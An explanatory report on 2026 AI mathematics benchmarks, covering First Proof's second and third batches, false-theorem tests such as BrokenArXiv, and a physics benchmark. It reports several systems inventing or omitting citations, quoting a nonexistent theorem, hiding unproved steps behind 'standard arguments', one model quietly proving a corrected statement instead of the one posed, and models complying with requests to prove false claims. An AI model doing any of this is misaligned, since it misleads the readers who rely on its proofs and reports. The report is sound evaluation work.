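As t grows, the first bound falls and the second rises. They meet at t = 1/√3, where both equal √3, so β is at least √3. If the far end is on the shorter arc, β is at least √5. The calculation still works for the triangles, because shortening the border and lengthening A and B only makes the inequalities stricter. Finding A and B again takes more work.

ProofCouncil, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all solved the problem by following Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil adapted some parts line by line and kept his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. UCLA's solution uses the same labels and cites two older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited him only as background for the second half of the problem, although the part that followed his paper was its solution to the first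 half.

Solving this problem took adaptation as well as recall. Momus applied Schwartz's published theorem directly and failed, because the theorem is about paper, which cannot stretch, and so does not apply to these triangles. The other three systems had to rework the proof. Schwartz had written beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own, but none of the three solutions fit that description.

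The second half of the problem is to show that lengths just above √3 are possible. ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles, a construction that surprised the referees. UCLA's harness approximated a known smooth band with flat pieces. This half of ProofCouncil's solution is more original than the first, which was closely copied.

### Problem 1: a technique without its author

An automorphism of a mathematical structure rearranges its elements but preserves the relations between them. For the rational numbers with addition, multiplying everything by 3 is an automorphism, because 3x + 3y = 3(x + y). Multiplying by any other rational number except 0 also gives an automorphism. If we know where an automorphism sends 1, we can work out where it sends every other number. For example, if 1 goes to 3, then 2 goes to 6, and 2/5 has to go to 6/5 because five copies of 2/5 add up to 2.

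The number 1 therefore works as a reference point for every automorphism of this structure. Slaman and Kalociński asked whether there is a structure whose automorphisms are all computable but have no finite set of reference points that works for all of them. There is, and their own example is a modified version of the rational numbers.

Three systems found valid examples. The referees noticed that the solutions from UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro resembled each other and work by Dan Turetsky, which neither solution cited. They thought it reasonably likely that these two systems had used his technique, partly because his paper's title shares key words with the problem.

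This evidence is weaker than that for Problem 2, because someone who thought of the technique independently would write a similar proof but would be very unlikely to choose the same four labels as Schwartz. ProofCouncil's solution is more likely to have been derived. Its ideas were very similar to those in the human proof, but that proof was unpublished and the referees did not report any missing citations. Both proofs could still draw on a common source that nobody noticed.

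### Problem 4: a theorem that does not exist

A map can stretch a shape in one direction and shrink it in another. Turning a 1 × 4 rectangle into a 2 × 2 square doubles one side and halves the other, so every area stays the same. Larry Guth's problem concerns the limits of this freedom in four dimensions. A map takes a four-dimensional box R onto another box S without increasing the area of any surface inside R. The shortest side of R is much shorter than the shortest side of S. The task is to prove that at least one of two things is true:

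- The product of R's two longest sides is at least a fixed fraction of the same product for S.
- The volume of R is at least a fixed fraction of S's volume multiplied by √(S₃/S₂), where S₂ and S₃ are the second-shortest and second-longest sides of S.

Mathematicians had already solved a simpler version, in which only part of R has to cover S. Guth's main new idea is a way to tell the two versions apart, so a system that adapted the nearest known proof would lack the idea needed to solve this problem.

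ChatGPT 5.5 Pro avoided the difficulty by quoting a theorem that is essentially the problem. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a real paper by Guth, which contains no such statement. UCLA's harness proved a weaker result that follows from standard facts. Momus stated two false inequalities, which a simple check would have exposed, since doubling the size of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32.

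ProofCouncil's attempt was better. The referees thought its first half made real progress beyond the existing literature, though it lacked Guth's most original idea.

### Problems 5 and 3: arguments that were new

Problem 5 is about a string fixed at both ends. Its shape smooths out over time, as heat does along a metal rod, while random noise shakes it. It also gets an infinitely concentrated push wherever its height is exactly zero. The question is whether the string can have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour, and it cannot.

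In his advance statement, Jonathan Mattingly, one of the authors, explained that the push is too irregular for the classical methods. One he listed uses Girsanov's theorem, which describes when adding a push to a random process changes how likely outcomes are without making impossible outcomes possible. The human proof is instead based on how the influence of the starting position fades in the long run.

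ProofCouncil found a way to use Girsanov's theorem after all. It first used the stochastic sewing lemma, a result by Khoa Lê, to show that the push is small enough for the theorem to apply. The lemma adds up random effects over many short time steps and uses the fact that they partly cancel. Similarly, a counter that moves one step up or down on each of 10,000 coin tosses typically ends about 100 steps from where it started, because most of the steps cancel. ProofCouncil then showed that any outcome with probability zero for the string without a push in its long-run state also has probability zero for the string with the push at any later time. Uniqueness follows by a classical argument.

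This intermediate result is stronger than the one in the human proof because it holds after any finite time. The human proof also uses the sewing lemma, but differently. ProofCouncil's proof is the best example of derivation in the batch. None of its main tools was new, but all three referees judged it correct and original.

In Problem 3, a prize of 1 is divided among several envelopes, and you keep each envelope independently with probability p. On average you keep an amount p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the chance of keeping at least that amount is p or more, however the prize is divided.

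With p = 0.4 and three equal envelopes, you have to keep at least two, and the chance of that is only 0.352. Examples with two or three equal envelopes rule out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. The authors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, suspect that every p up to 1/3 works, but nobody has proved this.

Their main idea was to connect the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. The conjecture is that if n numbers have a nonnegative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the groups of k numbers also have a nonnegative sum. The two problems are closely related because choosing k envelopes out of n at random is much like keeping each one with probability k/n. A partial result on the conjecture by Alexey Pokrovskiy settles every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

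No system noticed this connection. ProofCouncil came close, because its main tool was a slightly different form of the conjecture, stated in terms of colourings. But it did not recognise the conjecture, so it never found Pokrovskiy's result. It did prove the inequality for p = 1/k, and also for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. When k is even, the second family repeats the first (2/8 is 1/4), but the referees thought the results for odd k (2/7, 2/9 and so on) were new. In nearly the reverse of Problem 2, ProofCouncil failed to recall the relevant literature but proved something original without it.

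The other systems also had trouble with the literature. Momus repeated a published argument for p = 1/k without citing it. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. One of UCLA's lemmas is false. A slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open.

### Missing citations and false ones

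The referees found missing or wrong citations in at least 24 of the 39 solutions. The two faults occurred in different places:

| Verdict | Solutions | Left out a relevant work | Gave a wrong or invented citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Failed | 22 | 5 | 10 |

When a correct proof lacks a citation, readers can mistake an argument adapted from the literature for one the model worked out itself. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that "one might call it plagiarism" if a human had done it. In failed solutions, models often gave a wrong citation instead of proving the hard part. Telling models to check their references did not solve the problem, and the harnesses' own citation checks missed many errors.

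Invented sources were already common in the first batch. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) sorted the errors First Proof had described into four types, including citation fabrication and what they call premise smuggling. Grok 3 failed similarly in 2025 when it made up a definition of an inclusion system.

An invented source can also be quite specific. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a question, taken from a December 2025 paper, about what fraction of the points in a network of one-way connections must be removed to break every loop. The correct answer is 3/7, but 90% of the models' attempts gave 2/5. More than half of Gemini 3 Flash's answers cited a 1988 proof of the 2/5 result by Speckenmeyer. Speckenmeyer did work on graphs in the 1980s but never proved this result, which is false.

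### Detailed easy steps and missing hard ones

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest one. In Problem 9, UCLA's harness explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. In Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro covered easy material at length, then dealt with the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works irrelevant to the claim. In Problem 5, it correctly identified the key point but supported it with a misquoted result.

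Mathematicians skip steps too, and "by standard arguments" is a common phrase in journal papers. This is usually acceptable because authors skip what experts find easy and can fill in the details if a referee asks. Human authors who abuse the phrase risk their reputations.

The systems used such phrases in very different situations. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 9 described some results as standard when they came from recent papers, so adding the citations would have been enough. In Problem 8, the claim that the referees tried and failed to prove appeared as a known fact, although it is not in the literature. A reader cannot tell from the wording which case applies. Martin Hairer made a similar complaint in Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), saying that AI "somehow doesn't write in an honest way" and that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself a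 proof is right.

Training may encourage this style, because an automatic grader like ProofGrader would reward it. ProofGrader gave credit for well-organised lemmas around a false central claim. But a model that skips a step may still be able to do it. GPT-5 supplied a mostly correct full proof when Feldman and Karbasi asked for one, whereas the one-shot rules of the second batch did not allow such requests. Asking each system once to expand its least detailed step would take little extra work and would show which gaps it can fill.

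### Does success near the literature mean recall?

Many of these findings could support the view that AI systems only recall. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The systems solved problems close to published work and failed on the others.
2. They succeeded because the published work gave them the solutions.
3. A system that gets its solutions from published work is only recalling.

The first premise has some support. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that systems tended to do best on problems similar to existing results. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the literature, either in subject or in the ideas needed to prove them.

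But there are exceptions in both directions. No system solved Problem 10, although its human proof is a counterpart of a published proof about groups. Problem 7 concerns a newly defined object, but all four systems solved it. The mathematicians who wrote Problem 6 said there was little related literature and called their argument rather novel, but two systems wrote essentially flawless proofs.

Precedents are also easier to find after a problem has been solved. Problem 1's authors stressed that their solution avoided the standard methods, but a referee later pointed out that Turetsky's work makes the problem much easier. If a system had solved Problem 4, a sceptic could have pointed out that one of the main techniques in Guth's proof was already in the literature, as Guth himself wrote. People have less reason to look for precedents when every system fails a problem. The advance statements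 help, but they record only the precedents the authors knew about.

Published work clearly helped on Problem 2. In general, though, problems far from the literature are also likely to be harder, and a lack of precedents does not explain every failure. Schmitt, whose team built ProofCouncil, told Castelvecchi that on some unsolved problems the systems lacked one more unexpected idea, while on others they had the right approach but could not work out the details. Only the first kind of failure suggests that a system has trouble finding new ideas.

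Even when published work helped, it is hard to tell whether a system remembered it or looked it up, because the computers that ran the harnesses could download papers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took in about 100,000 tokens on Problem 2, far more than the problem statement contains, so it probably read other sources during the run. It took in under 5,000 tokens on Problem 6, which suggests it looked up little or nothing while writing that proof.

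The definition of recall covers both memory and search, but the difference affects what the test measures. A system that finds the right paper among millions, understands it and reworks its proof within a day shows a different skill from one that learned the proof in training.

The third premise is the weakest, because it treats adaptation as recall. By that standard, several of the human authors were only recalling too. Schwartz's solution to Problem 2 adapts his own earlier proof, and part of Milojević and Sudakov's argument generalises one by Alon and others. Schwartz deserves credit for inventing the ideas he reused, but reworking a proof takes skill whoever invented its ideas.

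The word "only" is also too strong if the referees were right about ProofCouncil's proofs of Problems 3 and 5. The batch supports the weaker claim that the public systems of June 2026 were much better at adapting known proofs than at finding new ideas. They sometimes found new ideas, and the best examples came from the harness that did best overall.

### Tao's spectrum

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay that grew out of his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July, Terence Tao treats contamination as a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe his view as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or combines known results in ways that can be legitimate research.

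A spectrum from recall to reasoning fits the second batch better than a choice between the two. The first half of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 is fairly close to the recall end, its proof of Problem 5 is well towards the reasoning end, and the two solutions that may have used Turetsky's technique are somewhere between them. No model simply reproduced a solution, because the organisers had chosen unpublished problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4 doesn't fit on the spectrum, because it has the form of a recalled solution but there was nothing to recall.

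Even an original proof draws on earlier work. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao attributes AI's success to mature theories and textbooks. Mathematicians depend on these too, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous open problem may need only a small change to existing methods. They add that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old ones. A referee's verdict after two days at Harvard is therefore a first estimate of how original a proof is.

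### Tests with false statements

Referees can compare a proof with the literature, but they cannot see how the system would have handled a slightly different problem. Some researchers test this directly by changing a true statement into a false one and asking the model to prove it. A model that checks each step should get stuck, but one that only matches the statement to a familiar theorem may write out a proof anyway.

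In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a model to turn competition problems from 2025 into false theorems, and experts reviewed the results. The collection has 504 false theorems, according to INSAIT's *BrokenMath*. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. SOOHAK, a benchmark by 64 mathematicians, includes 99 problems that are deliberately contradictory or have no clear answer. The Decoder reports a similar finding in *Math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*.

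The most informative test for research mathematics is BrokenArXiv, part of the MathArena platform that *Beyond Benchmarks* describes. In the original version, a model changed a true result from a new paper into a plausible statement that contradicted it, and a person reviewed the change. The models being tested were then asked to try to prove the false statement.

One example is about Lights Out, a game on a network with a light at every point. Pressing a point switches its own light and those of its neighbours. All the lights start on, and a network is called extremal if the only way to turn them all off is to press every point. The true theorem is that a network is extremal exactly when every point has an even number of neighbours and the network has an odd number of matchings, which are sets of connections in which no two share a point. The altered version counts only perfect matchings,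 which cover every point.

A square refutes the altered version. It is extremal and has seven matchings: the empty one, four single sides and two pairs of opposite sides. Only the two pairs are perfect matchings, so the number of perfect matchings is even. Most models found this counterexample, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed in three of its four runs. In one it claimed to prove the false statement, and in the other two it corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version.

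Every model failed on another example, from set theory. The statement to be assessed was that a certain equivalence holds in two or more dimensions, but the equivalence fails in three. Most models proved the two-dimensional case and asserted that the rest followed, the same fault the referees saw in the second batch. Adaptation also tends to go wrong this way, since the models assumed that a known argument would still work in higher dimensions, where the mathematics is different.

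The MathArena team showed three models the 56 altered statements from the March 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, along with the true originals, and asked whether each one was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 81.3% of the true statements and rejected 60.7% of the false ones. The two weaker models, GLM 5.1 and Step 3.5 Flash, rejected fewer than half of the false statements. All three were therefore biased towards accepting statements as true.

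However, Gemini scored only 13.8% on the same false statements when the prompt asked for a proof. Some of that failure must come from a tendency to comply with the request, because the model could often tell that a statement was false when given the option to say so. Letting it criticise and revise its proof up to twice raised the score to 34.8%. The main remaining problem was that models kept trying to repair proofs of statements they should have rejected.

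These results are already out of date for the best models. GPT-6 Astra did so well on the original version that the team made the test harder in August 2026. The false statements are now mostly real conjectures that a new paper has just refuted. This is a better test of recall, because the older literature may support the wrong answer. The models can use a computer but not the internet. In 168 answers to the August questions, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It called the statement false in 77 answers and reported that it could not prove it in the other 91.

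A model could achieve this by never claiming to prove anything, so the team also gave a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the true versions of 53 statements from September. It attempted each one twice:

| Response | True statements | False statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admitted an incomplete proof | 34 | 49 |
| Rejected the statement | 2 | 55 |

The model responded to the mathematics and not just to the wording of the request. The counts do not include how many of the 70 claimed proofs were correct, so they are better evidence of the model's reliability than of its ability to find proofs.

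All four of GPT-6.1 Sol's outright errors (the two false statements it claimed to prove and the two true ones it rejected) came from the same question. In each, it relied on a theorem published in 1996 that the new paper had disproved. A mathematician who trusted the theorem would probably have made the same mistake.

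## First Proof's third batch and what ten problems can prove, October 2026

Four months after its second batch, First Proof tested five AI systems on ten new problems. The best system solved nine and the runner-up solved seven. On a test this small, a gap of two problems can easily be luck.

### Rules that penalise wrong proofs

Mathematicians again contributed problems they had solved but not published. The limit on proof length rose from eight pages to 12. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), every submission went through a first round of refereeing before the editors chose ten. The editors ran the systems between 2 and 5 October, giving each 24 hours and no human input. Thirty reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade the anonymised solutions.

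In October the reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, whereas in June each solution had received a single verdict. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1. Two or three reviewers scored each solution, and it counted as correct if the average was at least 0.5.

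Averaging gives a lot of weight to a reviewer who finds a serious error. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67, which is a pass, but 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which is a fail. That is reasonable for proofs, since an error counts even if only one of three reviewers notices it, but it is unfair if the dissenting reviewer has misunderstood the argument.

The negative scores were meant to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no good proof, because a missing answer scored 0. Suppose a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. A draft with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the system should withhold it. At a 50% chance the expected score is zero, and above that the system should submit. If reviewers give flawed proofs −0.5 on average, the break-even chance falls to one in three.

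This incentive conflicts with the way most people read the results, which is to count the problems solved. Take a system that has five drafts with a 90% chance of being correct and five with a 30% chance:

| Policy | Expected number solved | Expected total score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submit all ten | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Withhold the five weak drafts | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Withholding the weak drafts doubles the total score but makes the system look worse in a headline. A mathematician who has to read the proofs would probably prefer this policy, because it raises the share of submitted proofs that are correct from 60% to 90%.

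Models are poor judges of their own work, so a system may not recognize which of its drafts are weak. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the June problems with Ansatz, a harness in which several copies of a model propose intermediate claims. When the copies reviewed their own claims, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh copy then reviewed 206 of the claims that had passed and rejected 20. The researchers did not choose all 206 at random, so the rejection rate across all the passed claims may differ from 10%, but self-review did let through claims that a separate reviewer rejected.

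### Nine, seven, four, three and none

| System | Developer | Models | Web search | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | IMProofBench team | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra Pro and models from Anthropic and Google | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra without an added harness | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | Team led by Yuanjie Ren | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
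| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 (5 withheld) |
| Humanize | Team led by Zhengyang Zhang | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | No | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Four systems got full marks for correctness on the two problems that Jiang and colleagues label "rhizomic topology" and "hyperfield cubes". Only ProofCouncil solved "flow entropy" and "Tyurin mirrors". It failed only on "geodesic boundaries", which GPT-6 Astra solved with an average score of 0.67.

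The Ansatz harness also failed to solve the geodesic boundaries problem, after using about nine hours and 83 million tokens. Jiang and colleagues ran it on the October problems after First Proof had published them, using GPT-6 Astra without web access. Ansatz's own verifier accepted its proofs of the other nine problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil solved, but no expert has graded Ansatz's proofs. GPT-6 Astra had solved the geodesic boundaries problem in a single submission without a harness, so a harness doesn't always add to what its model can do.

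MerLean is a clearer example. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and a newer model but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone.

Siege was the only system to withhold answers. Three of its five submissions (60%) were correct, compared with 40% for MerLean, which answered everything. Nobody graded the withheld answers, so the results can't show whether Siege was right to withhold them. Siege's score is also a poor measure of Claude Opus 5.5, because Siege ran without web search and at the model's high reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra ran at its maximum setting.

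ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra $36. That is about $210 and $5 per solved problem, down from $531 and $23 in June. GPT-6 Astra's costs fell faster, so running ProofCouncil now costs 52 times as much as running the plain model, up from 27 times. First Proof worries that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. The October prices support this concern only in part, since almost any mathematician can afford $36 for seven proofs, but the last two or three problems cost most of $2,000.

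A count of correct proofs leaves out the quality of the citations and writing, which were scored separately. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. If a pass had also required adequate citations, GPT-6 Astra could have passed at most four problems. First Proof still found the citations substantially better than before. The writing remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

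### How much luck is in a score out of ten

Suppose a system has some fixed chance of solving a problem of this kind, and we want to estimate that chance from its score. A 95% Wilson interval contains every success rate p for which the observed share, p̂, is within 1.96 standard errors of p:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 7 out of 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. A system with a 40% success rate would solve four of the ten problems on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 1.55. A score of seven is three problems, or 1.94 standard deviations, above that average, so 40% is only just inside the interval.

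For 9 out of 10, the Wilson interval is about 60% to 98%. The simpler formula in many textbooks calculates the standard error from the observed share instead of p, and gives 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100%, which matters when a score is close to zero or full marks.

The two intervals overlap a lot, but both systems attempted the same problems, so it is better to compare them problem by problem. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra both solved the same six. Of the other four, ProofCouncil solved three and GPT-6 Astra solved one. If the two systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these four problems, and a split at least as uneven as 3–1 in either direction would occur 62.5% of the time. ProofCouncil may well be better than the model it is built on, since it also came out ahead in June, but these ten problems provide almost no evidence of that.

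The same is true of MerLean's poor result. The most lopsided split possible with its score is 3–0 in GPT-6 Astra's favour, and two equally good systems would split 3–0 one way or the other a quarter of the time.

A test would need roughly 60 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 90%. Five systems would then produce 300 solutions. Thirty reviewers graded 45 solutions in October, so at that rate First Proof would need about 200 reviewers. It would also need 60 unpublished lemmas, and a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable ones a year.

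More problems would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make the sample representative, because the editors chose problems that humans had already solved in at most 12 pages. Results on even a thousand such problems would be little evidence of how often a system can solve open problems or problems with 80-page proofs.

### Why June and October don't add up to twenty

Pooling the two batches gives a larger sample but doesn't estimate any one system's success rate, because a different OpenAI model took each test. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved 5 of 10 problems in June, and GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 in October. The pooled result is 12 of 20, with a narrower interval of 39% to 78%.

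The tests differ too. The October problems could have longer proofs, wrong answers carried a penalty, and an average score replaced the editors' verdict. In June, the editors could side with two reviewers who wanted minor revisions over a third they thought too harsh. In their survey of formal mathematics, Jiang and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the whole workflow, including the model's version, its tools, its budget and how people reviewed the output. By that standard, almost everything that defines a First Proof score changed between the two batches.

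Keeping the batches apart also makes it harder to measure progress. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if it gets credit for a June problem for which it had no entry. Without that credit, the gain is three.

The June figure for OpenAI's models is not in doubt, but the rise from five to seven could easily be due to chance. If we shuffled the 12 successes at random among the 20 problems, the two batches would differ by at least two successes about 65% of the time. Other evidence, such as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, gives good reason to believe that it is much better at mathematics than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The two First Proof scores are consistent with that but add little evidence for it.

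### The open-weight gap

Ten problems are enough to show a very large difference. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems that Humanize failed, and Humanize solved none that GPT-6 Astra failed. If the two systems were equally good, the chance of a 7–0 split in either direction would be 1 in 64. Every Humanize solution contained major errors. Humanize's run cost about $2,000, more than ProofCouncil's.

First Proof concludes more broadly that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May 2026. Its main evidence is the reviewers' opinion that Humanize was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put Humanize more than ten months behind.

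The score of zero can't establish a lag of that length. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 10 goes up to 28%, and in February public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had given the First Proof team correct proofs of only two of ten problems. A system with a 20% chance on each problem has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of solving none. GPT-5.2 Pro might easily have scored zero in October too, particularly as the proofs could now be more than twice as long. The case for a long lag therefore depends on what reviewers saw in the solutions and how well they remembered what older models had written.

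There was also only one open-weight entrant, which used Kimi K3, and it differed from the leading systems in more than its model. It had no web search, which may have hurt it on problems where the nearest published proof helps a great deal, and its harness may have been worse. MerLean's result shows that a strong model can do badly inside a harness, so a fairer test of Kimi K3 would run it in ProofCouncil or without a harness.

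First Proof plans to run a fourth batch in the first half of January 2027, testing open-weight and closed systems separately to find out how the open-weight ones fail. Problems that open-weight systems can sometimes solve would be more informative than another set on which they score zero. But the new batch won't measure the gap between the two groups unless both also get some of the same problems.

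### Money from the companies under test

Anthropic and OpenAI donated money for the third batch, and both had systems in it. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also contributed, as did the US defence research agency DARPA and two funds. First Proof describes the donations from Anthropic and OpenAI as unrestricted and says it used them only for scientific and outreach work.

This arrangement is much less worrying than OpenAI's initially secret funding of FrontierMath. First Proof named its donors when it announced the results. It also published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the reviewers' reports, the costs, the logs and the code for the harnesses. A mathematician who suspects that reviewers were too lenient with GPT-6 Astra can check its proofs.

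The results themselves show no obvious favour to the donors. Anthropic's system came fourth, and First Proof's summary draws attention to OpenAI's poor citations.

A published record is less useful for checking decisions made before the test, such as which problems to include and how to score them, and it can't correct the emphasis of a press release. The headline in October was that the open-weight entrant had solved nothing. That is convenient for companies that sell access to closed models, but the broad claim about a gap between open and closed models rests on one system. The record does make that claim easier to test, because anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3 and run it on the same problems in a better harness.

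### Fifty problems in physics

Test-makers can use many more problems if nobody has to read the solutions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics and graded only the final answers. Most answers were numbers that a model could not easily guess. If a contributor's answer was a formula, the team added specific values to the question to make the answer a number.

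A typical problem changes something in a published calculation so that the old answer no longer applies. None of the problems are open questions. One is to find the Page time of a model black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out. An earlier paper did a similar calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, but this problem is set in four dimensions. Solving it means adapting the equations and then solving them numerically, with care at the endpoints where they break down. A co-author of the earlier paper needed about a day to do this.

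Chandra and colleagues ran five agents once with web search and once without:

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers cost $116, a little over $2 per problem. With 50 problems, the Wilson interval is 89.5% to 99.6%, much narrower than First Proof can give with ten. It is slightly too narrow because some of the problems are linked. GLM 5.3, for example, did worse with web search mainly because it made a sign error early in a linked set and carried it through the later problems, so those wrong answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

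The agents lost little without the web, even on problems that depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This fits the pattern in First Proof's second batch, where systems did best when they could adapt a known argument. The errors fit this pattern too. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas without changing them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 similarly took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data.

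The open-weight models scored about half, while Humanize scored zero. The comparison is loose because the models and subjects differ, but an open-weight model that can carry out a specialist's calculation may be much further behind when it has to find and write a complete proof.

### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues initially gave GPT-6 Astra a lower score because they marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the specialists who had set those problems. In every case, the specialist found a subtle error in the original solution, and GPT-6 Astra's answer was right under the corrected solution. A later check found that two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the team accepted every convention the agents had chosen.

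Wrong answer keys make a model look weaker than it is, as they did on FrontierMath, but they become easier to notice as models improve. Suppose the keys are right 92% of the time, a model is right 98% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the model and the key disagree, the key is wrong about four times in five. For a model that is right only 42% of the time, like GLM 5.3 in the web-search run, the key is wrong in about one disagreement in eight, so nobody would recheck it every time they disagreed. This may partly explain why most of FrontierMath's errors went unnoticed until 2026.

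Rechecking only the answers that a strong model seems to get wrong is biased, because it can raise the model's score but never lower it. If the specialist and the model make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody rechecks them. Independent slips in a long calculation are unlikely to match, but some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A fairer check would also have a second specialist solve a random sample of the problems on which the model and the answer key agree.

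The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed in the physics test gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their solution involves some play on the terms in the question. None of the five agents found the intended answer. A program can only mark all five answers wrong, but a physicist reading them could judge whether any was a reasonable answer to the question as written.

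## Unsolved problems as the test, August to December 2026

Humans had already proved every statement in First Proof, so GPT-6 Astra's seven correct solutions in October could not show whether it can settle a question that nobody has answered. Open problems test this directly, and they have no existing solution for a model to memorise or answer key that could be wrong.

A model can still get a lot of help from the literature, because most well-known open problems have published partial results. For example, mathematicians had proved many special cases of a conjecture by Erdős and Simonovits about networks before GPT-6 Astra proved it in full. A correct solution can therefore fall anywhere on Tao's spectrum from recall to reasoning except at the recall end, where a model reproduces a known proof.

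Grading is harder without a known answer. Two earlier benchmarks, HorizonMath and Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems, use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as a network with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. The requested object may also not exist, in which case no model can pass. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of its 50 problems are unsolvable for this reason. The alternatives are written proofs, which experts have to read, and Lean proofs, which a program can check.

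### Successes without a denominator

By August 2026, AI companies had announced solutions to several open problems. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao complains that most of this evidence does not come from controlled experiments. Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They also often leave out the cost, the amount of human help, and how close the solution was to published work.

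OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced on 1 August, presents solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The company put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The number of attempts matters because ten successes in 15 attempts would be much stronger evidence of the model's ability than ten in 1,000.

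An announced solution may also have been published already. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, did not know about.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth criticism, that nobody had compared models on the same open problems. A model may be the first to solve a problem only because its developer was the first to try it.

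### What survived of 700 attempts

Google DeepMind had reported its failures in an earlier study. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, the harness that later attempted First Proof's first batch, on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Experts graded 200 of its solutions and found 13 meaningfully correct. Jiang and colleagues report that eight of the 13 were already in the literature.

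| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that experts graded | 200 |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 |
| Already in the literature | 8 |
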